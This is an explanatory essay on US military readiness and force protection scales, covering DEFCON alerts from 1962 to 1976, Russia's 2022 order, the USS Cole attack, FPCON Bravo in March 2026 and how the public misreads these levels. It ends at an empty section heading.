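In Korea the level also affects who commands the troops. South Korea took back peacetime control of its forces in December 1994, but it and the United States left wartime control with their combined command. When the level rises to DEFCON 3, the American general who leads that command takes over the South Korean units assigned to it. A South Korean president who agrees to DEFCON 3 therefore also agrees to put much of the country's army under a foreign officer, which is a reason to hesitate even when North Korea looks threatening.

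## How a raised level affects adversaries, crews and the risk of accident

Unlike declaring HURCON 1, which has no effect on the hurricane, raising a DEFCON level affects the crisis, because the adversary can see many of the preparations and may respond with its own. According to the Arms Control Association, the Soviet Union also raised its nuclear alert levels in October 1962, though not as high as the United States did.

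A higher level also creates hazards inside the force. In a conference transcript published by the Pentagon's Defense Atomic Support Agency, a participant named Hemler explained that forces grow more alert with each condition of readiness and that "more and more people get involved". Those people handle live weapons, work longer hours and follow procedures they rarely use, so they are more likely to make mistakes at a time when an adversary is most likely to misread a mistake.

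### The secret readiness test of October 1969

In October 1969 President Nixon wanted to make US nuclear forces readier in a way that Soviet leaders would notice but the American public and US allies would not. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird sent him a plan on 11 October. The Department of Defense's *Test of U.S. Military Readiness* (1969) called for actions "discernible to the Soviets, but not threatening". Commanders had to carry them out without spending extra money, consulting allies or neglecting essential missions, and the Pentagon needed a plausible explanation for the public.

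SAC stopped all its training flights on 13 October and put as many bombers as it could back on ground alert. Other commands stopped theirs two days later, because the planners wanted readiness to appear to build up over several days. In the Mediterranean, the Sixth Fleet cut its transmissions to give the impression of unusual activity. The planners intended to continue until US intelligence showed that the Soviets had noticed, but to stop by 25 October in any case.

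Several commands had orders to make their forces as ready as they could without changing DEFCON. The plan gives no reason for this limit, but a change would probably have violated the plan's other conditions. NORAD's readiness could be raised in a period of tension only after consultation with Canada, and a new DEFCON would have triggered every action in the prepared plans, including any that looked threatening.

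Spokesmen were to tell any reporters who asked that the forces were merely testing their readiness. In practice, according to *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002), they could say only that they did not comment on readiness tests. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the test records that by 20 October Laird's staff was asking whether the public line could last and whether the risks were manageable.

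In a *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1969), General Earle Wheeler proposed a second phase, to run until 30 October, in which the US would send the Soviets signals of growing intensity. The Navy kept as many missile submarines at sea as it could and watched Soviet ships bound for North Vietnam more closely. Late on 26 October, SAC began flying nuclear-armed bombers over Alaska on 18-hour sorties. But planners rejected a proposal to fly more reconnaissance missions along Soviet borders, because the flights could cause an incident.

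Wheeler and his commanders did all this without knowing why. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, knew the purpose but wasn't confident of achieving it. On 20 October he told Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York that there was a 30 percent chance of success. Eighty minutes later he told his old mentor Fritz Kraemer that "something we are doing" had a 10 percent chance.

US intelligence agencies watched for a response and found very little. The CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969), dated 27 October, identified only one activity that seemed clearly related to the test. Other events could explain the rest. Two Soviet missile ships had turned around in the Red Sea on 21 October, for example, but Somalia had a coup that day and three US ships were nearby. China had gone on alert around the time it opened border talks with the Soviet Union. The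 CIA saw no general Soviet alert, and no mention of the US posture in the Soviet press or in diplomacy. (Its memo came too early to cover much of the reaction to the bombers over Alaska, which had been flying for less than a day.)

The Soviets did detect some of the activity. Wheeler reported on 22 October that their navy had noticed the American ships in the Gulf of Aden, and the Joint Chiefs recommended keeping them there. But Soviet leaders could know about the ships without understanding what Washington wanted. There was no crisis between Washington and Moscow at the time, and the Arms Control Association suggests that Soviet leaders may have found the alert pointless or not credible.

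Historians still disagree about what Nixon wanted. Burr and Kimball think he was trying to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to make concessions, and Sagan and Suri's *The Madman Nuclear Alert* takes the same view. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians had full access to the classified record and still couldn't settle the question. They also considered whether Nixon wanted to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China. The evidence for the Vietnam explanation is stronger. During the test, Nixon's chief of staff wrote in his diary that Kissinger had signals going around the world to "jar" the Soviets and North Vietnam.

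Burr and Kimball's judgement that the test achieved nothing depends partly on this reading. The Soviet Union gave no help over Vietnam. If the purpose was instead to deter a Soviet strike on China, then the result was the desired one, but nothing links it to the test. Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote to Laird on 6 November that he could hardly measure the operation's success when he didn't know its objectives. Soviet intelligence officers had little chance of understanding the message if he couldn't work it out himself.

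### The decision of October 1973

Four years later Kissinger, by then also secretary of state, wanted to send a signal Moscow couldn't miss. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. By 24 October Israeli forces had trapped Egypt's Third Army, and a UN cease-fire wasn't holding. That day the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told Washington that his country might send troops on its own to enforce the cease-fire. Late that night Kissinger's crisis group ordered DEFCON 3 for US forces worldwide.

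Accounts differ on why Nixon wasn't at the meeting. William Burr and Jeffrey Kimball, writing for the Arms Control Association, state that he was drunk and reeling from the Watergate scandal. In his memoir *Years of Upheaval* (1982), Kissinger recalled that Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, did not want to wake the president, and took this to mean that Nixon was too distraught to take part. In his own memoirs (1978), Nixon wrote that he called for a firm response that evening and raised the possibility of an alert. These accounts could all be partly true, since Nixon could have asked for firmness early in the evening and been unfit for a meeting later. But Nixon had the strongest reason to portray himself as in command, and none of the three accounts places him at the meeting.

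Accounts also differ on the intelligence behind the US alert. According to Smithsonian magazine, US agencies reported that the Soviets had put seven airborne divisions on alert. Soviet supply flights to the Middle East had also changed in a way that suggested troops might be coming. The news agency JTA reports a more alarming interpretation by the historian Tim Naftali, who read Nixon's declassified CIA briefings. In his interpretation, the US alert followed intelligence that a Soviet ship was carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt.

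Officials may have seen both reports as well as Brezhnev's message. The weight they gave each matters for judging the order, because DEFCON 3 looks more proportionate as a response to nuclear weapons in Egypt than to a letter. There is little evidence from the other side. Quandt (2023), who ran the National Security Council's Middle East office at the time, notes that Arab documentation of the war is much less complete than the American and Israeli records.

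Burr and Kimball call Brezhnev's message a bluff and the alert an overreaction, and write that the Soviets were disconcerted but did not react. The two sides were already dangerously close at sea. Pilots from the carrier USS Independence circled at 15,000 feet above Soviet warships and watched the decks for missile smoke. One of them, Robert Rubel, told Smithsonian magazine that they hoped to radio a warning before they died.

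The alert became public almost at once. At Kissinger's news conference on 25 October, a reporter asked whether the administration had ordered the alert to distract from Watergate. Burr (2009) found that Air Force officials later tried to treat the alert as a secret in historical documents, although it had been widely known for decades.

### Korea in August 1976

The alert in Korea three years later accompanied a specific military operation, so its message is easier to identify. On 18 August 1976, a team of Americans and South Koreans went to trim a poplar that blocked the view between guard posts at Panmunjom, in a jointly patrolled area on the border. North Korean soldiers attacked them with axes and killed two American officers.

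Kissinger's crisis group met in Washington without knowing why North Korea had attacked. The Clements Center's *North Korea Tree* describes the group discussing what the North Koreans had hoped to gain. Some officials wanted to sink North Korean ships or bomb harbors. South Korea's President Park suggested luring the North Korean guards into a fight with 50 taekwondo experts. Washington chose General Stilwell's plan to go back and cut down the tree with a large force backing the work party.

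US forces in Korea went to DEFCON 3. A newspaper report of 21 August, *U.S. jets to join build-up in Korea*, described this as midway between peace and war and said it had cancelled leave for 42,000 American troops. More aircraft arrived from abroad. A message in the files of the Ford Presidential Library (1976) warned that government lawyers would probably conclude that adding 18 F-4s and 20 F-111s "substantially enlarges" US forces in the area. That phrase is close to the wording of the War Powers Resolution, which requires a president to report such increases to Congress.

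The planners timed the operation so that North Korean radar would pick up waves of American aircraft just as North Korea heard about the tree. At least a dozen B-52s flew from Guam and turned just short of the border. They carried no bombs, because loading bombs would have taken extra hours and the planes were there to be seen. Engineers cut the tree down to a stump within minutes while the North Koreans stood by, and one North Korean leader later offered something close to an apology.

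Jerome Martin, an Air Force historian, told Smithsonian magazine that this DEFCON change both made the forces readier and showed that the United States might act. But the level was only part of the signal. North Korean commanders could see bombers on their radar and soldiers at the tree, and they would have seen both whatever level Washington had chosen.

The operation could also have gone very wrong. At a briefing the night before, someone asked what would happen to an infantry company near the tree if the North Koreans opened fire, and the officer drew an X through the company's name. *The August 1976 Incident Revisited* (Hayes, 2018) argues that the two countries came close to nuclear war. North Korea held back during the show of force, but we can't infer from that how likely it was to do so beforehand.

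### Whether alerts deter

People who believe that alerts deter argue that an adversary who sees readiness rise will conclude that surprise is no longer possible and that the United States takes the matter seriously enough to accept some burden. Barry Blechman and Douglas Hart developed a version of this argument for the 1973 alert in *Political utility of nuclear weapons* (1982). They asked why both superpowers took significant military steps that October, when theories of deterrence implied that a balance of nuclear forces would keep them from moves that risked escalation. They argued that the alert was useful because it raised the danger for both sides, and so showed Moscow how much the outcome mattered to Washington.

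Burr and Kimball think such threats had lost most of their force by then. Each side could destroy the other, so carrying out a nuclear threat would have been suicidal, and the threat wasn't very believable. Blechman and Hart's argument partly survives this objection because it only requires people to believe that a confrontation between two alerted forces could get out of control, not that Nixon would choose a nuclear war.

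It is harder to tell whether Brezhnev would have sent troops without the alert. He sent none, but that could be because the alert deterred him or because he had been bluffing. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein interviewed former Soviet officials for *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994) and concluded that Soviet leaders had not intended to intervene. The Soviet Union also lost much of its reason to send troops on 25 October, because Egypt dropped its request for a joint Soviet-American force and the United States was pressing Israel to spare the Third Army.

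On this evidence the alert probably prevented little. Calling it an overreaction is harsher, because that judgement relies on knowledge of Soviet intentions that Kissinger didn't have that night. The conclusion about the 1969 alert is more certain, because officials looked for a response at the time, using every source they had, and found almost none.

Leaders may also be unable to control the message an alert sends. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied the alerts of 1960, 1962 and 1973, and argued in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985) that senior officials poorly understood the operations their orders set off, which made it hard to hold an alert at the intended level. In 1962, for example, White House staff learned at a morning meeting that SAC would go to DEFCON 2 at ten o'clock, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 24* (1962). SAC's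 commander, General Thomas Power, then spoke to his crews about their readiness over open radio, where Soviet listeners could hear him, apparently without asking Washington first.

Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, made the same complaint about 1973, saying that Kissinger "had no clue" about the specific operations that DEFCON 3 involved. If so, Kissinger used the alert as a signal without knowing much about what it would have the forces do.

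### Accidents during the 1962 alert

Sagan returned to the Cuban missile crisis in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near-accidents with US nuclear weapons. Many of his cases resulted from measures commanders had taken because of the alert.

Around midnight on 25 October 1962, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sounded the klaxon that ordered interceptors to take off. Pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air rockets. They had heard there would be no practice alerts at DEFCON 3, so they believed a war had started. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

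The rule against drills made sense because crews who suspect a drill may hurry less, but it also removed the pilots' best reason to doubt the klaxon. On Guam in 1973, the B-52 navigator Steve Winkle heard the klaxon and at first took it for another exercise. The only visible difference from a drill was that the senior officers who usually came to watch had stayed away.

A second incident occurred at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, a test-launch site where SAC put nuclear warheads on missiles during the crisis. On 26 October the base launched an Atlas missile without a warhead across the Pacific, in a test scheduled before the crisis that nobody had cancelled. A Soviet observer who knew about the warheads could have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack.

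Two days later, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to land near Tampa, Florida. NORAD waited, but there was no explosion. The operators had been running a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they had confused the two. The Air Force had turned the Moorestown radar toward Cuba because of the crisis, to improve warning of an attack, and that change led to the false alarm.

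Leitenberg (1995), drawing on Sagan and Blair, uses the term "cascading accidents" for accidents and warning failures during crises. Several minor failures could occur together, and each could make the others look like evidence of an attack. For example, a false radar report would have been harder to dismiss if nuclear-armed interceptors had just taken off in Wisconsin.

Defenders of the system reply that no safeguard failed completely. SAC kept nearly 3,000 nuclear weapons ready for weeks, and none exploded by accident or was launched without authority. Someone discovered the error in every incident. A Hudson Institute paper discusses what Sagan called "the catch 22 of close calls", in which the same event can be evidence either that a system catches its mistakes or that it nearly missed one.

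The officer at Volk Field improvised with his car, which was not a planned safeguard. People at Moorestown could tell the warning was false because Tampa was still there, but that kind of check is no use when the warning concerns a larger attack. Still, a single radar's report of one missile was unlikely to start a war, and officers at NORAD did wait. The record supports the defenders' claim that the system had several layers of protection. It gives much less support to the idea that those layers would have kept working through many more alerts like this one, since US strategic forces have never gone through another.

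The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) proposes taking US land-based missiles off high alert and removing rapid-launch options from nuclear plans, so that the missiles would not return to high alert in a crisis. Submarines at sea would remain ready, and an adversary can't easily destroy them, so there is less pressure to launch their missiles early. The US would lose one way of signalling resolve, but that loss may be small, since the signals of 1969 and 1973 seem to have achieved little.

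### Tired crews and slow returns to normal

Crews can keep up a high readiness level for only a limited time. Ed MacNeil flew an FB-111A bomber from Pease Air Force Base in New Hampshire. In his account, retold in Smithsonian magazine, his telephone rang at 1:30 on the first morning of the 1973 alert. At seven, he and his navigator received folders containing their secret war orders. A second officer had to be present whenever anyone held one of the folders, until guards took charge of the bomber.

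The FB-111A had a crew of two, so each man had to keep the other in sight. Neither could sleep, or go to the bathroom alone, until the aircraft was ready at 6:30 that evening. By then they had slept less than two hours in the previous 36. MacNeil expected an order to move the bomber to another airfield if the crisis worsened. The weather was close to the minimum for flying, and the aircraft was heavier than any he had flown. He wrote that he was "becoming uncomfortable with the odds".

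The two-officer rule protected the war orders, and the crew of a larger aircraft could have taken turns to rest. The rule became dangerous only when combined with a small crew, a sudden alert and bad weather. Someone in Washington reading the DEFCON 3 plan would probably not have seen the problem.

Fatigue is a reason to lower the level quickly, but an adversary may see an early return to normal as a loss of nerve, or a late one as preparation to attack. Blair pointed out that once leaders have ordered a worldwide DEFCON, they can only rescind it, not adjust it. In practice they have rescinded it for one force at a time. In 1973 SAC went back to normal about three weeks before the Sixth Fleet did. SAC's bombers were far from the Soviets and needed their training flights. The fleet was still close to Soviet warships, and Kissinger's group didn't let it move away until late October.

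Some forces took even longer to stand down after the Cuban crisis. More than two months after Kennedy's speech, Legere (1962), in *Memorandum from L.J. Legere to McGeorge Bundy, December 28*, passed on the Joint Chiefs' recommendation for "a further reduction to approximately normal readiness levels". Even then, the plan was to keep two high-altitude reconnaissance flights a day over Cuba, four low-level aircraft on 12 hours' notice and eight more on 24.

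### Russia's order of February 2022

On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin publicly ordered his strategic forces into what the Arms Control Association translates as "special combat readiness". Outside experts didn't recognize the term, and it didn't match any known Russian readiness level. Russia's defense minister, Sergei Shoigu, reported the next day that the nuclear forces had put more personnel on duty. Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on those forces, suggested that the order might also have activated the command system so that it could transmit a launch order, which it can't normally do in peacetime.

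US officials reported no unusual movement of Russian nuclear weapons in the following days. In April the CIA's director, William Burns, said that the agency had seen little practical evidence of deployments to match the talk of higher alert. These statements suggest that Russia had not dispersed its missiles or armed its bombers. The order could still have had an effect, because additional staff in a command post are hard to see from outside.

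In 1969 Nixon had moved forces without announcing it, and Soviet leaders gave no sign of understanding what he meant. Everyone understood Putin's announcement as a threat, although he moved very few forces. It is difficult to say whether the announcement influenced Western decisions, because NATO governments had ruled out sending their own troops to fight in Ukraine before he gave the order.

The United States left its own nuclear alert level unchanged. To avoid any misunderstanding, it also postponed a Minuteman missile test planned for that week, and later cancelled it. The missile was to have flown from Vandenberg, where the Atlas test had gone ahead in 1962.

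## Force protection conditions on military bases

The force protection conditions (FPCON) are the scale meant for guarding US bases against terrorists, though the Pentagon used DEFCON 3 for that purpose on 11 September 2001. The five conditions are Normal, Alpha, Bravo, Charlie and Delta. Until June 2001 the armed forces called them THREATCONs, short for terrorist threat conditions.

FPCON changes more often than DEFCON and is much less secret. *FPCON 101* (Brimage-Gray, 2024) notes that bases display the current condition prominently, so a delivery driver can read it on the way in.

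### What each condition requires

The most recent public list of measures is in an enclosure to the Department of Defense's *DoDI 2000.16* (2006), an instruction that sets antiterrorism standards for the armed forces. The current list is in a later edition that the department doesn't make public. The measures below are a sample from the 2006 list.

| Condition | When commanders declare it | Sample measures |
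|---|---|---|
| Normal | A general threat of terrorism exists, but routine security is enough | Guards control the entrances and search some people and vehicles at random; staff lock rooms and buildings that are not in regular use |
| Alpha | The general threat has increased, but its nature and extent are unpredictable | Commanders keep personnel and their families informed about the threat; staff review security plans and manage risks to food and water |
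| Bravo | An increased or more predictable threat exists | Guards inspect trucks and delivery vans for bombs; staff keep vehicles, crates and trash bins away from buildings |
| Charlie | An incident has occurred, or intelligence indicates that terrorist action is likely | The base recalls extra personnel, logs everyone who enters or leaves and limits flying to essential flights |
| Delta | An attack has occurred in the immediate area, or intelligence indicates that one on a specific place or person is imminent | Guards identify every person and vehicle without exception; schools close; aircraft stay on the ground or divert unless they have specific authorization |

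Each condition includes the measures of all the conditions below it, so guards at a base at Bravo still carry out the random searches that Normal requires. A commander can skip levels, but a base that goes straight from Normal to Charlie must start the Alpha, Bravo and Charlie measures together.

The middle column describes danger, which the Joint Chiefs' definitions of DEFCON don't do. This makes FPCON easier to mistake for a threat rating, and so do the notices on bases. Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina has one poster for each condition. Its *ALPHA* (2024) explains that Alpha applies when an attack is possible but nobody has specific information about one. It doesn't list any of the measures, presumably because they are restricted, so a visitor learns when a commander would declare Alpha but not what the base does differently.

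The posters specify how long commanders must be able to maintain a condition. They must be able to sustain Alpha indefinitely. Shaw Air Force Base's *BRAVO* (2024) sets the same requirement for Bravo, but warns that a long period at that level will probably affect missions and the running of the base. Charlie can last for several weeks, but may cause hardship for the unit and its people.

Delta usually lasts only a few days because its measures stop much of a base's normal work. An airfield that has grounded most of its flights can't train pilots or move cargo. Parents have to look after their children when schools close, and guards work extra hours to identify everyone at the gate. Commanders therefore usually declare Delta for one place under a specific threat and lower the condition as soon as they can. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, however, Delta applied much more widely.

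### Extra measures and random measures

Commanders can add a "plus" to a condition, which means that the base carries out some extra measures without moving fully to the next condition. In early 2015 the Pentagon was at Alpha with selected measures from Bravo, according to the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Security levels boosted at DOD facilities nationwide*. "Alpha Plus" was then the standard condition for bases in the United States, as WTVD's *US Military Bases Raise Security Status Due to ISIS Threat* (2015) reported.

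A base at Alpha Plus typically picks two or three measures from a list and changes them at random. It might send armed patrols along the fence for two days, then switch to looking for people watching the base. Some measures stay in place almost all the time, such as checking the identity card of everyone who enters.

Changes to the security routine are meant to make the base hard to study. A person planning an attack might watch the gate for a week to learn when patrols pass and which vehicles the guards search. If the routine changes every few days, those observations soon go out of date. Random searches also suit a base with too few guards to search every vehicle, because the guards might stop any driver.

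Secrecy and random measures make it hard for outsiders to tell what a condition involves on a given day. When the Pentagon went from Alpha to Bravo in May 2015, its spokesman Steve Warren wouldn't describe specific changes because an adversary could use the information. He said only that bases would generally check visitors more thoroughly and that some might have longer lines.

That month US Northern Command, the unified command for North America, began to vary the condition itself. *NORTHCOM Raises Threat Levels at U.S. Military Installations* (2015), a Military.com report, quotes Preston Schlachter as saying that "sporadic random elevation" of force protection would be the new normal and that the rise to Bravo wasn't a response to any specific threat. Someone who saw a base go to Bravo under this policy couldn't conclude that its commander had learned of a new danger, because the rise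 might have been random.

### The threat level and the commander's decision

The US military has a separate threat rating for terrorism. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Antiterrorism Program Support to Force Protection* (2025), the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) sets a threat level of low, moderate, significant or high for every country. DIA analysts use all available intelligence and input from the unified commands and the services.

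A commander chooses the force protection condition by considering the threat level together with how vulnerable the base is, how many guards are available and what the measures would cost. Edwards Air Force Base's *DOD force protection conditions employed to protect people assets* describes the choice as an operational decision, and cost as a significant factor in which measures a commander adopts and keeps.

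Two bases in the same country can have the same threat level but different force protection conditions. Suppose one is a small office on a busy city street and the other is an airfield surrounded by miles of empty land. A truck bomb could get much closer to the people in the office, so its commander has good reason to declare a higher condition, even if analysts consider the two equally likely targets.

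A commander can also raise the condition when the intelligence hasn't changed. In September 2011 the Pentagon raised it for the tenth anniversary of the September 11 attacks. The U.S. Air Force's *Pentagon raises force protection level for US bases* quotes Janet Napolitano, then secretary of homeland security, as saying there was no specific or credible intelligence of a plot for that date. U.S. Northern Command's *USNORTHCOM announces additional security measures at installations* describes another order, in which the command cited "world events" and said it knew of no specific threats to bases.

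These orders were consistent with the rules, since Alpha and Bravo don't require a specific threat. And terrorists might choose to attack on an anniversary. But the commanders were taking precautions, and an analyst could have disagreed with them about the likelihood of an attack without thinking either decision was wrong.

The name THREATCON obscured this distinction, and people confused the military's threat conditions with the State Department's separate system for assessing threats. At an overseas post, diplomats and military staff might both talk about the "threat level" and mean different things. In June 2001, the Pentagon changed the name to force protection condition and issued new *DoD Antiterrorism Standards* (2001), which replaced an edition five months old.

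The names of the individual conditions and their measures stayed the same, but the new name at least indicated that a commander was ordering protection.

### Who sets the condition

The unified command for a region sets a minimum condition for the bases in it. A local commander may set a higher condition but not a lower one. Northern Command sets the minimum for the continental United States, and the commands for Europe, Latin America and other regions do the same for theirs.

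The rule applies by location, even to the headquarters of another unified command. US Central Command, which is responsible for operations in the Middle East, has its headquarters at MacDill Air Force Base in Florida. In May 2015 its chief of staff told the staff there that Northern Command's commander had decided to raise their condition from Alpha to Bravo (CENTCOM, 2015). Central Command had to accept that minimum in Florida, although it could set the minimum for a base in Kuwait.

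A regional minimum prevents a local commander from saving money by leaving a base poorly protected. Commanders can still use their local knowledge to add measures that suit their base. After the order of May 2015, the Air Force Academy in Colorado began admitting only people who had a Defense Department identity card or an authorized escort. Other bases could meet the same minimum without doing this.

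The disadvantage of a regional minimum is that a quiet base may have to carry out measures its commander considers unnecessary. The regional commander can't assess every base individually and has a strong reason to be cautious, since setting the minimum too low could leave hundreds of bases exposed.

### The attack on USS Cole

On 12 October 2000 the destroyer USS Cole stopped to refuel in the port of Aden, in Yemen. Two men brought a small boat full of explosives alongside and detonated the explosives, killing 17 sailors and wounding more than twice as many.

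The port was under THREATCON Bravo when the USS Cole was attacked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cole Probe Raises Security Questions*. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Terrorist Attack on USS Cole* explains that every visiting US ship had to file a force-protection plan. Higher military authorities had approved the Cole's plan.

Soon after the attack, Admiral Vern Clark, the head of the Navy, said that the crew had been in the posture Bravo required, with armed sailors on deck (HeraldNet, *USS Cole was taking proper precautions, Pentagon says*). This was natural to assume because the ship had an approved plan and everyone agreed on its condition.

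The Cole was at Bravo, which prescribed 62 measures, according to AMU Edge, a publication of American Military University. The Navy's investigating officer concluded that the captain, Commander Kirk Lippold, had failed to implement about 30 of them, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Tragedy Update* (2001).

One of the missing measures was keeping fire hoses ready to use against small boats and boarders, which the guidelines called for. Lippold decided not to, apparently because he thought the hoses wouldn't strengthen the ship's defenses, according to News On 6's *Navy Decides Against Cole Penalty*. Some of the crew saw the attackers' boat approach and assumed it was another harbor craft, there to collect trash or provide some other service, and nobody challenged it.

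Navy officers disagreed about whether the missing measures mattered. The investigating officer thought Lippold might have prevented the attack or reduced its effects by carrying out more of them. Admiral Robert Natter, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, rejected part of the investigation's findings. He concluded that Lippold had made reasonable decisions in the circumstances, and that even carrying out every Bravo measure perfectly would not have prevented or deterred the attack. Clark and the secretary of the Navy, Richard Danzig, agreed with Natter, and the Navy punished nobody on the ship. *Navy Announces Results of its Investigation on USS Cole* (2001) sets out this reasoning.

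There is good evidence that the crew was poorly prepared for an attack by boat. Clark said that Lippold had no specific intelligence about a plot and lacked the training, equipment and local security support to stop one. Central Command had last assessed the harbor's vulnerability in May 1998, more than two years earlier, and three other assessments had concentrated on threats from land. AMU Edge adds that the Navy's force-protection training also focused on land threats. The attackers had apparently been planning for at least 18 months.

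But Natter's conclusion doesn't fully address the investigating officer's, because Natter considered whether the measures would have deterred or defeated the attack. The investigating officer also thought they might have reduced its effects. This weaker claim is easier to defend, since a bomb does less damage if it goes off farther from the hull. The crew might have stopped the boat at a distance, or at least made the attackers set off the bomb early. Nobody can test this, and senior officers were judging a system they were responsible for.

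The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that Defense Secretary William Cohen asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to look again at whether anyone in the chain of command deserved blame. Cohen later said that senior leaders, himself included, should have examined the range of possible threats more vigorously.

Whichever officer was right about the bomb, a declared level does not prove that its measures are in place. Clark knew the ship's condition and that it had a plan, but he still gave the public a mistaken account of its defenses. An investigator had to check the measures one by one to find out what the crew had done, and the Navy did this in detail only after 17 people had died.

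If Natter was right, the list itself was inadequate, because a crew that carried out all 62 measures would still have been open to this attack. A compliance check in Aden would have shown which Bravo measures the crew had not carried out, but not whether the full list could protect a ship from a bomb in a small boat.

### Bravo worldwide in March 2026

The United States and Israel began a major military campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with missiles and drones against US bases in the Middle East. On 2 March ABC News reported that all US military bases were at FPCON Bravo, citing a US official. Several foreign reports repeated the news, including RBC-Ukraine's *After Iran strikes, US raises threat level at bases worldwide* (2026).

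The report of a worldwide change relies on an unnamed official, which is limited evidence, but announcements from individual bases support it. The bases on Guam went from Alpha to Bravo on 1 March, according to the Marianas Business Journal. The local command told visitors to expect more random antiterrorism measures and said normal operations would continue, with changes to access and base activities.

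On 2 March, the Marine Corps Logistics Base in Albany, Georgia, announced that the commander of U.S. Northern Command had ordered heightened security at the gates of all the command's installations (Copello, 2026, *Security Advisories*). Guards would check everyone's identification and inspect vehicles at random. The order also suspended the Trusted Traveler Program, which had let a person with military affiliation vouch for the other people in a car.

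The Albany notice didn't mention Bravo or any other condition. It was still more useful to a driver than the news reports, because it explained what would happen at the gate.

The change may have been small at some bases. Roza (2020) reported in *Security heightened at domestic US military bases amid rising tensions with Iran* that Bravo was already the baseline for Northern Command's bases in January 2020. The command added further measures that month after a US strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. If Bravo was still the baseline in 2026, "all bases at Bravo" meant a higher condition on Guam but only some extra measures at many bases in the United States.

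Some news outlets made the change sound much larger than it was. The Ukrainian site Glavcom ran the headline *Пентагон оголосив найвищий рівень готовності для всіх військових баз США* ("The Pentagon has declared the highest level of readiness for all US military bases"). The article's first sentence gave the condition as FPCON Delta, but the next paragraph gave it as Bravo and correctly explained that Charlie and Delta were higher. The Delta claim also contradicted ABC News, which Glavcom cited as its source.

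Other outlets made the same mistake to a lesser degree. RBC-Ukraine called Bravo the second-highest level and then named two levels above it. Sky News Arabia announced a state of maximum alert in its headline, *تصنيف "برافو".. حالة تأهب قصوى في جميع القواعد الأميركية*.

The confusion may have started with a phrase in the original report. According to Sky News Arabia, ABC News described Bravo as the highest level of security before an attack is considered imminent or likely. *Armata SUA a ridicat nivelul de alertă de la Baza Deveselu*, a Romanian report from Antena 3 CNN about a US missile-defense base, uses the same description. It is accurate, because Charlie is the first condition that requires a likely attack. But an editor who shortened it to "the highest level of security" would have made Bravo sound like the top of the scale, and anyone who then looked up the name of the top condition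 would have found Delta.

The measures made a worldwide Delta implausible. Delta grounds or diverts most aircraft, and the United States was fighting an air war. It is also meant for the immediate area of an attack or a specific threat, and commanders expect to sustain it there for only a few days. Mircea Mîndrescu, a retired Romanian general, told Antena 3 CNN that he would regard Bravo as normal in such a situation.

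Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey and MacDill in Florida raised their level to Charlie in the week of 16 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Drones over base where Rubio, Hegseth live raise security concerns* (2026). At MacDill, a suspicious package closed the visitors' center for hours that Monday, and a separate security incident kept people sheltering in place for hours that Wednesday. An Air Force spokesperson said commanders adjust security at their bases based on local threat assessments.

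The Inquirer said Charlie means that a commander has intelligence indicating that an attack or danger is "possible". That understates the threat, because an attack is already possible at Alpha, while Charlie requires an incident or intelligence that terrorist action is likely. The newspaper correctly ranked Charlie second-highest, below Delta.

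## Why the public reads these levels as danger gauges

In March 2026, reporters who announced a worldwide "highest level of readiness" mistook FPCON Bravo for the top of its scale. They also treated an order about base security as a report on the level of danger, and people read DEFCON the same way. Drivers can see guards checking cars at a base gate, but hardly anyone outside the armed forces sees what a DEFCON order makes a unit do, so most people know only the number.

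### Slang, films and reference articles

Some people read the scale upside down, treating higher numbers as more severe. In everyday speech, "going to DEFCON 5" can mean losing one's temper, and a 1995 video game about a conflict was titled *Defcon 5*. The film *Olympus Has Fallen* (2013) presents DEFCON 4 as being at war, although Strategic Air Command (SAC) spent much of the Cold War at that level. Smithsonian magazine describes "a high DEFCON level" as slang for a situation that needs extreme action, a phrase that works whichever end of the scale the speaker thinks is more severe.

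Films have probably also encouraged the idea that the whole country has one level, which rises with the chance of war. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager gets into a NORAD computer and starts a simulated Soviet attack that officers take for a real one. They go to DEFCON 3, relax to 4, return to 3 and then go through 2 to 1 as the attack seems to get closer. In *A House of Dynamite* (2025), the level goes from 4 to 2 to 1. Forces go to DEFCON 3 against aliens in *Independence Day* (1996) and against an asteroid in *Armageddon* (1998).

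A screenwriter can use a DEFCON number to show that things have got worse without explaining the military preparations, such as recalling crews from leave. The wall display in films has a real precedent. The Aviationist reproduces a 1972 photograph of a missile warning center with a DEFCON panel, set to the level for a simulation. Unlike a cinema audience, the officers at those consoles had the plans for each level.

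Reference articles make a subtler mistake. The Aviationist describes DEFCON as a threat ranking. The title of Al Jazeera's Arabic reference article, *نظام التأهب الحربي "ديفكون" مقياس الجاهزية العسكرية الأمريكية* (2026), correctly calls DEFCON a measure of American military readiness, but the article's account of the system's origins lists estimating the seriousness of military threats as one of its aims.

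Even government auditors have mixed up the two kinds of scale. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress, wrote in a footnote to *Homeland Security* (2004) that the FPCON system "rates threats and sets specific measures" for military facilities. FPCON sets measures, but the military rates threats on a separate scale.

### Websites that publish a "current DEFCON level"

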